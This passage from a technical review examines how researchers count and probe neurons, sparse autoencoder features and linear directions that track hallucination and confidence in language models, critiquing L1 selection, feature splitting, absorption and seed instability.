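Suppose neurons A and B carry exactly the same signal, but B's activity is always 98% of A's. A probe that needs a total equal to A's activity can get it in several ways:

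| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00λ |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01λ |
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.02λ |

All three make the same predictions, but the first has a slightly lower penalty, so the list will include A and leave out B. If B were slightly stronger than A in another sample of answers, the list would include B instead. Neither list would show that the omitted neuron carries the same information.

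With an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, the best solution is instead a weight of 0.51 on A and 0.50 on B, because two weights of about 0.5 have about half the sum of squares of a single weight of 1. But an L2 penalty also gives almost every other neuron some weight, so it doesn't produce a short list.

Real neurons aren't perfect copies of each other, and an L1 penalty may keep both members of a pair if averaging them removes enough noise. Still, statisticians know the problem well, and Cavus and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Zou and Hastie on how L1 selection chooses arbitrarily within groups of correlated variables.

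This is a problem for using the count to measure redundancy. L1 selection could list just one of a thousand exact copies of a hallucination neuron, but it might list all sixteen neurons in a set whose errors were independent. Because the method tends to discard copies, a short list could come from a model with a single fragile neuron or from one with 999 spares.

### A second look at the lists

Cavus and colleagues tested the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on a medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used questions from TriviaQA, from the biomedical dataset BioASQ and from NQ-Open, which contains general web questions.

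| Model | Questions | Neurons selected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 |

Detection therefore replicated, and it was excellent on biomedical questions. In Gemma, nine neurons detected hallucinations much less well on TriviaQA than eight did on BioASQ. Across all six rows, though, longer lists tend to have a higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.81). This is the best support for counting in this group of studies, although it falls short of statistical significance. The correlation probably arises because the penalty is fixed, so a clearer signal justifies giving more neurons a nonzero weight. In that case, the count is a rough substitute for the AUROC, which the researchers have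 already measured.

The lists of neurons were much less reliable than the detection. Most of the neurons selected in Gemma had close substitutes. Of the 22 selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one unselected neuron. Cavus and colleagues don't say how many random neurons would have such a partner, so this may be common among the model's neurons.

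They also refitted the probe on five random resamples of the training answers and compared the lists of selected neurons. The overlap, measured as intersection over union, averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. At 0.47, two lists of ten share about six neurons, whereas two random lists of ten from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. The other four or so change with the sample. Switching to an L2 penalty changed the lists even more. When the same number of top-ranked neurons was taken under L2, that list included at most a quarter of the neurons originally selected.

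No neuron appeared on the lists for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Even so, a probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The signal can therefore transfer between datasets whose lists have no neurons in common, as one would expect if many different groups of neurons carry it. A few neurons did recur, including one in layer 16 that Cavus and colleagues found on two datasets in Gemma and again in MedGemma. They suggest silencing such neurons individually as a next step.

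Silencing Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this as a small causal effect, but silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered the share to 48.2%, so only one percentage point of the drop seems specific to the selected neurons. Their significance test compared the silenced model with the intact one, not with the random control. The drop is also puzzling, because silencing neurons that cause hallucinations should make a model more accurate. One possible explanation is that their lists include every neuron with a non-zero weight, and some of those may be more active during right answers.

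### Other prompts and other subjects

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection in five models on six kinds of task, from trivia to law and computer code. The overlap between lists was again moderate, averaging 0.467 when they changed only the random seed used to train the probe.

They also compared prompts that asked for a direct answer with prompts that told the model to think step by step. The two models below show that, on trivia, the number of neurons on a list can have little to do with how well they detect hallucinations.

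| Model | Neurons, direct answer | Neurons, step by step | AUROC, direct answer | AUROC, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Mini-4B | 131 | 55 | 0.876 | 0.982 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71 | 171 | 0.902 | 0.993 |

Detection improved by about 0.1 in both models, while the number of neurons fell by more than half in one and more than doubled in the other.

Probes transferred poorly between subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Law and science were a partial exception, with about 0.7 in each direction. Some probes did worse than chance, so neurons that predicted errors on one task predicted correct answers on another. Some test sets were very small, with as few as 26 examples, but the average decline was large in all five models.

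These results look worse than those of Gao and colleagues, whose trivia probes scored between 66% and 76% on biomedical questions. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Gao and colleagues tested their probes on another kind of factual question, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi included judging the tone of financial news and spotting security flaws in code. A wrong answer on those tasks is hardly a hallucination in the usual sense. The selected neurons seem to carry a signal about factual recall that transfers fairly well to other factual questions but poorly to very different tasks.

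Vaddi and Vaddi also silenced the selected neurons in three models. The rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant. They conclude that the neurons are useful markers of hallucination but that the underlying mechanism is spread over many more neurons.

### Accuracy against the number of neurons allowed

The number of neurons is more informative when researchers fix it in advance and measure how well a probe does. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call this k-sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They fit probes that use at most k neurons, for different values of k from 256 down to 1, and get a curve of accuracy against k instead of a single count.

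The table shows what such a curve can reveal. It gives the AUROC of a probe limited to k units for each of the three imaginary populations from the discussion of pooling.

| Population | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 independent units | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 correlated units | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 4,096 weak independent units | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

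The first curve is flat after 16 units, and the second is almost flat by 256. The third population looks almost useless until the probe can use hundreds of units.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to more than 100 properties of text, though not to confidence, in seven models. A single neuron was often enough to recognise that a passage was in French or in the programming language Go. Individual neurons that responded to a phrase such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other word pairs.

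A curve that rises with k can have more than one explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for "athlete" might need several neurons even if each was reliable for its own sport. Similarly, a model could have one neuron that detects geography errors and another that detects medical errors. Checking whether the neurons are active on the same questions would help distinguish specialized neurons from a distributed code.

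Sparse probes can also miss redundant neurons, for the same reason an L1 penalty does. To find the rest, Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeatedly removing the selected neurons and refitting the probe. This would measure spare capacity much more directly than the length of the first list does. If the best 16 neurons gave an AUROC of 0.80, the next 16 gave 0.79 and the fiftieth group still gave 0.75, the model would hold many usable copies of the signal.

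Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, plotted this kind of curve for hallucinations. They recorded neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Using one set of factual prompts, they ranked neurons by how much their average activity differed between right and wrong answers. They then trained probes on the top-ranked neurons using other questions. On TriviaQA, performance generally rose quickly over the first few hundred neurons and then levelled off. It was best with 512 neurons in Mistral-7B and with 256 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

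They also drew 250 random sets of neurons at each size from 4 to 256, matched to the selected neurons by layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons always beat the random average, but the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the selected neurons in Qwen had no advantage at any size. When the sets contained thousands of neurons, random ones did slightly better than the top-ranked ones even on the data used for the ranking. In Mistral, the random neurons had an AUROC of 0.829, against 0.825 for the top-ranked ones. This is probably because the top-ranked neurons repeat more of the same information than random ones do.

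*Readable but Not Controllable* (Derogar Odolou et al., 2026) found much the same on medical questions, where selecting neurons helped in very small sets and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that 200 units, about 5% of those available, recovered 98.3% of the AUROC of a probe that used them all. But the top-20 lists from different parts of the data had only four units in common. A small group of neurons can therefore work well even though many other groups would work about as well. This fits with the success of dense probes, which use all of a layer's activity.

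### Counting the neurons active during an answer

The number of neurons active while a model writes an answer does track confidence, at least on some tasks. This count doesn't require labeling any neurons, and it changes from one answer to the next, so it measures something about the answer rather than how many units the model devotes to confidence.

In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated a neuron as active if its direct contribution to the logit of the token being written was among the 500 or so largest. They counted how many different neurons were active at some point in the answer. Over 32 tokens, the count would be 500 if the same neurons were active every time and 16,000 if each token had an entirely new set. The count therefore measures how much the set of active neurons changes as the model writes.

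Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write 64 answers to each problem in AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Right answers activated considerably fewer neurons than wrong ones. Longer answers activate more neurons, but right answers still activated fewer than wrong ones after the same number of tokens. The count also rose with the entropy of the model's predictions, so it partly overlaps with output uncertainty.

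They then tried choosing, for each problem, the answer with the fewest active neurons. On two years of AIME problems, this raised accuracy from an average of 74.6% to 85.0%, almost as high as the 86.7% from taking the most common of the 64 answers. Choosing after only the first 32 tokens still gave 80.0%. The method compares answers to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the improvement. But the test had only 60 problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model improved by just 0.4 percentage points.

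On programming tasks, the method lowered this model's accuracy from 96.0% to 92.7% on one test and from 61.9% to 58.1% on another. In some cases, choosing the answer with the most active neurons worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that a good answer may need more neurons on these tasks because programming problems have many valid solutions and draw on a wider range of knowledge.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, also found that wrong answers activated more neurons than correct ones on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They compared different questions, though, so the result may partly show that hard questions activate more neurons whether or not the model gets them right.

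## Sparse autoencoder features for uncertainty and error

Neurons are awkward to count partly because each one may respond to several things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a different unit. An SAE takes a language model's activity at one layer, a list of numbers x, and converts it into a much longer list of feature activities f, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the original list from the features:

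f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b, while σ sets negative or weak values to zero. Each feature has a direction in the model's activity space, and its activity determines how much of that direction to add to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(f) is a penalty for having many active features.

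For example, an SAE could undo superposition in the toy network that holds five features in two neurons. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31. The SAE can multiply each reading by 1.45, subtract 0.45 and set negative results to zero, which leaves 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other four. This works only if few features are active at once, which is why the penalty is needed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the method as taking features out of superposition.

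In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a small, single-layer language model. Anthropic, which published the work, reports that they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Features also do better than neurons on some tests. For example, in *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) removed the most active units while Gemma-2 models recalled facts. Removing a single feature cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing a single neuron.

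We couldn't count a model's confidence neurons, but perhaps we can count its confidence features if each one stands for one thing. To do so, we need a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature is a bundle of simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set with these three properties canonical. Without them, the count may change with the training run, miss some features or include the same one several times.

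### Uncertainty and error in two models

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, made the most direct attempt to count such features. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. For each question, they recorded whether the model's preferred option was right and calculated the entropy of its probabilities for the four options. They labelled the lowest-entropy quarter of questions "confident" and the highest-entropy quarter "uncertain", and left out the middle half.

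This gives four groups of answers, of which they used three. To find uncertainty features, they looked for features more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. To find incorrectness features, they compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones. They called features that passed both tests at the 5% level "confounded".

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
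| Features in each layer's dictionary | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Layers | 32 | 42 |
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Shared | 102 | 934 |

Gemma has about twelve times as many labelled features as Llama, although its dictionaries are half the size. The labelled features make up 1.8% of Gemma's total and 0.1% of Llama's. Patel and colleagues suggest that the gap probably comes from how other teams trained and designed the two sets of SAEs. The experiment doesn't separate the SAEs' contribution from the models', so we can't conclude that Gemma devotes far more of its capacity to uncertainty.

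The counts also include an unknown number of chance results, because Patel and colleagues did not correct for running so many tests. If all of Llama's million or so features had been active on these questions but unrelated to confidence, at least 26,000 would have passed each comparison by chance. The actual counts are far lower, presumably because most features were rarely or never active on them. Both comparisons also use the same confident right answers, so a feature that happened to be unusually inactive on those answers could pass both tests and be counted as shared.

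Patel and colleagues then split the questions at the median entropy instead, so every question counted as either confident or uncertain. The approximate counts below follow from the percentage changes they report.

| | Llama, outer quarters | Llama, median split | Gemma, outer quarters | Gemma, median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 320 | 7,766 | 5,500 |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 90 | 3,778 | 2,000 |
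| Shared | 102 | 470 | 934 | 2,700 |

The shared category went from the smallest to the largest in Llama, even though the model, SAEs and questions were the same. Only about 19 of Llama's 255 incorrectness features (7.5%) kept that label, and most of the others moved into the shared category. Many features may therefore have looked specific to incorrectness only because the stricter split left too few questions to detect their link with uncertainty. The shared features were more stable, with 90% keeping their label in Llama and 63% in Gemma.

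### Suppressing the features

Patel and colleagues tested whether the models use these features by setting a feature's activity to zero and subtracting its contribution from the model's own activity. They tested up to five features per layer in each category, choosing those with the largest differences between groups.

Suppressing the incorrectness features had little average effect on accuracy. Of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% caused almost no change, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. Of the 195 tested in Gemma, 42% caused no change at all, and the average was −0.01 points. Patel and colleagues call these features inert, but they suppressed them one at a time, which can't distinguish features the model doesn't use from features that have many substitutes. The features' poor predictive performance is better evidence that they are irrelevant, since their AUROC was near chance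 in every layer of Llama.

Suppressing some uncertainty features lowered accuracy substantially, by 10.2 points for one in Llama's last layer and by up to 8.7 points in Gemma. A last-layer feature is close enough to the output that it may directly affect which answer letter the model writes, so these drops don't show that the models rely on an estimate of their own uncertainty.

The researchers first excluded any shared features whose suppression reduced accuracy or failed to reduce entropy. They then suppressed the remaining 55 in Llama together on new questions. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, and average entropy fell by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing random features that had passed the same screening barely changed either measure.

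I think the fall in entropy suggests that the shared features may normally help the model by keeping its confidence down, whereas Patel and colleagues conclude that they harm its output. The intervention made the model slightly more accurate but badly overconfident. An average entropy of 0.205 is possible only if the model gives its preferred answers an average probability of at least 85%, yet just 63% of those answers were right.

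A few of these features also predict errors well. A probe that used just three shared features from layer 18 of Llama had an AUROC of 0.787 for whether an answer was right. The model could raise its accuracy from 62% to 81% by answering only the 53% of questions that the probe gave at least a 60% chance of success. The entropy of the model's output did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805. The features are useful because they are available halfway through the model, but they may carry little information that the output doesn't. Patel and colleagues report no such test for Gemma, so we don't know whether its 934 shared features predict errors any better than Llama's 102.

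### One concept, many features

The number of features for a concept can change with the size of the dictionary, even when the model stays the same. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, one feature responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

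Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size using eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They copied features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so they had captured information it lacked. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary, so the smaller dictionary was far from complete.

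Features that closely resembled those in the smaller dictionary usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then added the same information twice. The larger dictionary had used part of its extra capacity for finer versions of features in the smaller one.

Some of these features were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each coloured shape, and a blue square activates only one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though the model has only six underlying features.

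Leask and colleagues found many such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE described 49,152 features using 2,304 simpler ones, about four for each original feature. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The decomposition is incomplete, since it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but it is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries aren't atomic.

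The number of uncertainty features could also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for being unsure and twenty for different subjects. A large one might instead have twenty uncertainty features, one for each subject, such as "unsure about history" and "unsure about chemistry". The model's confidence would be equally robust in both cases. *HalluSAE* (2026), which uses a dictionary of about 131,000 features, reports a strong correspondence between individual features and types of hallucination, such as changed numbers and confused names. If that is right, the number of error features may partly reflect how finely the dictionary divides errors.

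Chen, Cao and colleagues found that active features in a Gemma-2 model fell into similar regions in four dictionaries, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. They suggest that SAE features may be insensitive to dictionary size. Their result supports using SAEs to find roughly where a model stores something, but it doesn't support counting features, because the features in each region split into finer ones as the dictionary grew.

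Splitting alone can't explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, because Llama's larger dictionaries should then have given it the higher count.

### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

A feature can also fail to respond when its label implies it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead and carried the information about the first letter. When they suppressed this second feature, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. Suppressing it had no significant effect when they first removed the S direction from it.

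The cause is again the penalty on active features. Representing "short" takes two active features if the general and specific features are separate, but only one if the specific feature includes the S direction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general feature was present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time, always together with the general one. The SAE's version of the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where the general feature was present. The problem disappeared when the two features occurred independently.

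Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other teams had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

A general feature for being unsure could have similar gaps. If a model is always unsure about obscure footballers, the SAE might encode that uncertainty in an "obscure footballer" feature and leave the general one inactive on those questions. A researcher who counted only the general feature would miss this part of the model's uncertainty. Suppressing the general feature would also leave the uncertainty about footballers intact, and the researcher could easily mistake that for redundancy.

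### Different training runs, different features

An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and called it shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine of at least 0.7). In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had about 131,000 features each and shared 30% of them.

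Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear and accurate descriptions, so even a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in the next training run. If a researcher labels 100 confidence features in each of two SAEs and 30 match, the counts are equal, but the two lists together contain 170 different features.

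The amount of disagreement depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier dictionaries with high agreement were smaller and used an older design, which they also found to be more stable. They found less agreement as dictionaries grew, so using a larger dictionary is unlikely to produce a single correct list of features.

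Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they were active.

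The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the model's activity space. The SAEs seem to divide the same region along different axes each time. If so, the region a group of confidence features covers would be more reproducible than the number of features in it.

Good performance on other tests doesn't guarantee that features are reproducible, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A team that counts confidence features could repeat the whole procedure with several seeds and report how many features recur.

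### Labels about text and labels about the model

A feature with "confidence" in its label may have nothing to do with whether the model is likely to be right. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists one in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small as "phrases expressing certainty or confidence". GPT-3.5 wrote this label from text examples and the feature's activity on them. Those examples did not show whether GPT-2 would have answered a question correctly.

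The label may describe the text that activates the feature most strongly but not most of the rest. The feature is active on 6.8% of tokens, and expressions of certainty are surely much rarer than that in ordinary web text.

Neuronpedia describes another feature, in layer 9, as "phrases related to statements of confidence and assurance". It is active on only 0.4% of tokens, and the tokens it makes more likely include quotation marks, "He" and "His". That would make sense in news reports, where a quotation such as "We are confident of winning" often comes before more about the speaker. The feature probably helps GPT-2 predict how such a passage continues, and the confidence belongs to the person quoted.

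Counting the catalogue entries that match "confidence" would therefore count features for a kind of writing and miss features that track the model's errors under other names. A better test is to relate each feature's activity to whether the model answers correctly. When *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did this with 24,576 features in GPT-2, no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness.

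Some features seem to be about both the text and the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features in Gemma 2B that differed between right and wrong answers, measuring their activity just before the model began to answer. On ordinary text, the feature that best separated the two was active in passages about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Those passages would suggest a label like "information not available", but the feature also predicted the model's own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. Perhaps the model learned to represent missing information in other people's writing and reuses that representation when it lacks an answer itself.

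### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma-2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between.

For each feature, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by their lowest score of the four, which favours features that work for all four types. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-ranked feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but not on "LeBron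 James". They found the best known-name feature in the same way.

They then tested whether these features affect the model's answers. They asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. When they increased the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the feature's direction, it declined far fewer. Increasing the known-name feature led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

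A likely mechanism involves certain attention heads that retrieve facts about a name by attending to it. Increasing the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, so they retrieved less.

This is much stronger evidence of use than most studies of labelled units provide. But the steering was forceful, because the added vector was about twice as long as the model's whole activity vector at that point. The altered-weights experiment is more convincing because it only removes something.

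The study can't show how many such features the model has, because its selection rule keeps only one per category. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a different tool, transcoders, which approximate a layer's calculation instead of reconstructing its activity. It found entity features spread over layers 4 to 10, with 17 in layer 10 alone.

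### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic described how features like these could fit into a larger mechanism. Its researchers found that Claude models decline to answer by default, a result they called counter-intuitive.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features for being unable to answer is active by default when a user addresses the assistant. Features for familiar people and subjects inhibit this group. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the familiar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball". An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin doesn't inhibit the group, so the model responds with an apology. Increasing the familiar-name features for Batkin made the model name a sport seemingly at random.

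Features that respond to familiar names can activate even when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write, because his name had weakly activated these features. When the researchers inhibited the features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The features are therefore a useful but fallible proxy for whether an answer is right, and having more of them would not correct this kind of mistake.

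The account is also incomplete, and other parts of the model probably contribute to the decision to answer. Increasing the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Still, a small group of features can have a large effect on whether a model answers, much as a few entropy neurons can substantially change its output probabilities.

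### Features that rarely occur together

Relationships between features may also carry information about confidence. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) calls two features rivals if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. An uncertain model might partly activate several competing answers, which would strengthen rivalry.

Harshavardhan had Gemma-2-2B answer factual questions 20 times each, then selected 200 questions on which its answers varied a lot and 200 on which they varied little. Rivalry was significantly stronger for the first group in two of the 13 layers tested. The significance is probably overstated, because the test compared tens of thousands of pairs drawn from only 300 features, and pairs that share a feature aren't independent.

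Harshavardhan tried to predict whether an answer was right by measuring how strongly the directions of the 50 most active features opposed one another. This score had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability the model gave to its most likely next token. The score carries some information about accuracy without using any feature labelled for confidence. However, anyone who can read a model's features can usually read its output probabilities too, and those predicted accuracy better.

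Harshavardhan also pushed the model's activity along the line between two rival features. On average, this changed 20% of the answers, compared with 14% for a random direction, and the rival direction had the larger effect for 15 of 20 pairs. Any direction built from real features might affect the model more than a random one, so the comparison doesn't show that rivalry caused the larger effect. A fairer control would use pairs of features that aren't rivals.

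## Linear probes for confidence in language models

A linear probe uses every unit in a layer, so researchers don't have to decide which ones count as confidence units. The result is a single measure of how well the units' combined activity predicts whether an answer is right. Probes can pick up a signal that is too weak to see in any single neuron or feature, but it is harder to tell whether that signal is confidence and whether the model uses it.

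### Training and testing a probe

Researchers start with a few hundred or a few thousand answers that they have marked right or wrong. For each one, they record the model's activity vector, also called its hidden state, at one layer and one token. If h is the hidden state, the probe estimates the chance that the answer is right as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h is the weighted sum of the activities. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

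−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part penalises the probe for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The second is an L2 penalty, which tends to share the weight among similar units instead of picking one.

The researchers then test the probe on questions it has not seen. They also need separate data for choosing the layer. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers carried any signal, and independent chance errors moved each layer's measured AUROC about 0.04 away from 0.5. The best layer would then typically score about 0.58, and a team that reported only that layer would appear to have found a signal.

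Kadavath and colleagues introduced this kind of probe for language models in 2022 and called its estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know". They also described P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true when it reads that answer, which researchers can measure without a probe. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) credit the next step to Kossen and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to predict semantic entropy.

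To calculate semantic entropy, researchers have a model answer the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. If three of five answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A semantic entropy probe estimates this number from a single hidden state, which avoids generating the extra answers, and it can be trained without anyone marking answers right or wrong. But the probe learns output uncertainty, so it will tend to miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

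### One direction across many units

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with true and false answers. The probes distinguished true from false answers with an AUROC ranging from 0.80 in GPT-2 to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B.

The researchers supplied these answers, rather than having the models write them, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each one. Strictly speaking, the probes therefore detect whether a given answer is true. That is close to confidence but isn't the same as a model's chance of being right when it writes its own answer. Cho and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to that case.

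They also used partial least squares to measure how many dimensions the signal occupies. This method finds the direction in activity space that varies most closely with the right-or-wrong label, then the next most useful direction, and so on. The table gives the AUROC of probes that could use only the first few directions.

| Model | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
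| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

All 11 models did best with between two and eight dimensions. Performance falls with more dimensions because the extra directions mostly fit chance patterns in the training answers, so the best number probably depends on how many labelled answers the researchers have. In a second analysis of Qwen2-7B, performance on TruthfulQA peaked at 12 dimensions. For nine of the 11 models, the best score in the first analysis was 0.02 to 0.07 below the main reported AUROC, so a few dimensions may hold most of the signal but not all of it.

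A simple rule worked about as well as a probe within these few dimensions. It averages the hidden states for true and false answers separately, then classifies a new answer by which average is nearer. In GPT-2, 25 labelled answers were enough for an AUROC of 0.69. The hidden states for true answers therefore seem to differ from those for false ones mainly by an overall shift in one direction.

A one-dimensional signal can be spread across every unit. Suppose a layer has 768 units with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and true answers shift the hidden state by 2 along a direction with equal weight on every unit. A probe along that direction has a d' of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. Each unit shifts by only 2/√768, or 0.07, which gives it an AUROC of 0.52. A tuning test would probably label almost none of the units as tuned, although all 768 carry the signal. If the direction instead lay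 along one unit, the signal would still have one dimension, but that unit would have an AUROC of 0.92 and the others would be at chance.

No single sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained 35% or more. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 307 of the 24,576 features correlated with correctness. Cho and colleagues conclude that confidence is spread over many features.

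That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the probe. The autoencoder covered layer 6, whereas GPT-2's best probe used layer 11. The probe also combines hundreds of units, while the test assessed each feature separately. Seven uncorrelated features that each explained 5% would together match the probe. Some of the 307 features may respond to how an answer is worded, since those associated with false answers included features for hedging language, and those associated with true answers included features for names and numbers.

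### Steering, erasing and swapping

Cho and colleagues used three interventions, which they say support different claims. In the first, they steered Qwen2-7B by adding the probe's direction to its activity as it answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. The model normally got 56% wrong. Pushing it towards "correct" lowered this to 52%, and pushing it the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions, and directions perpendicular to the probe's, changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

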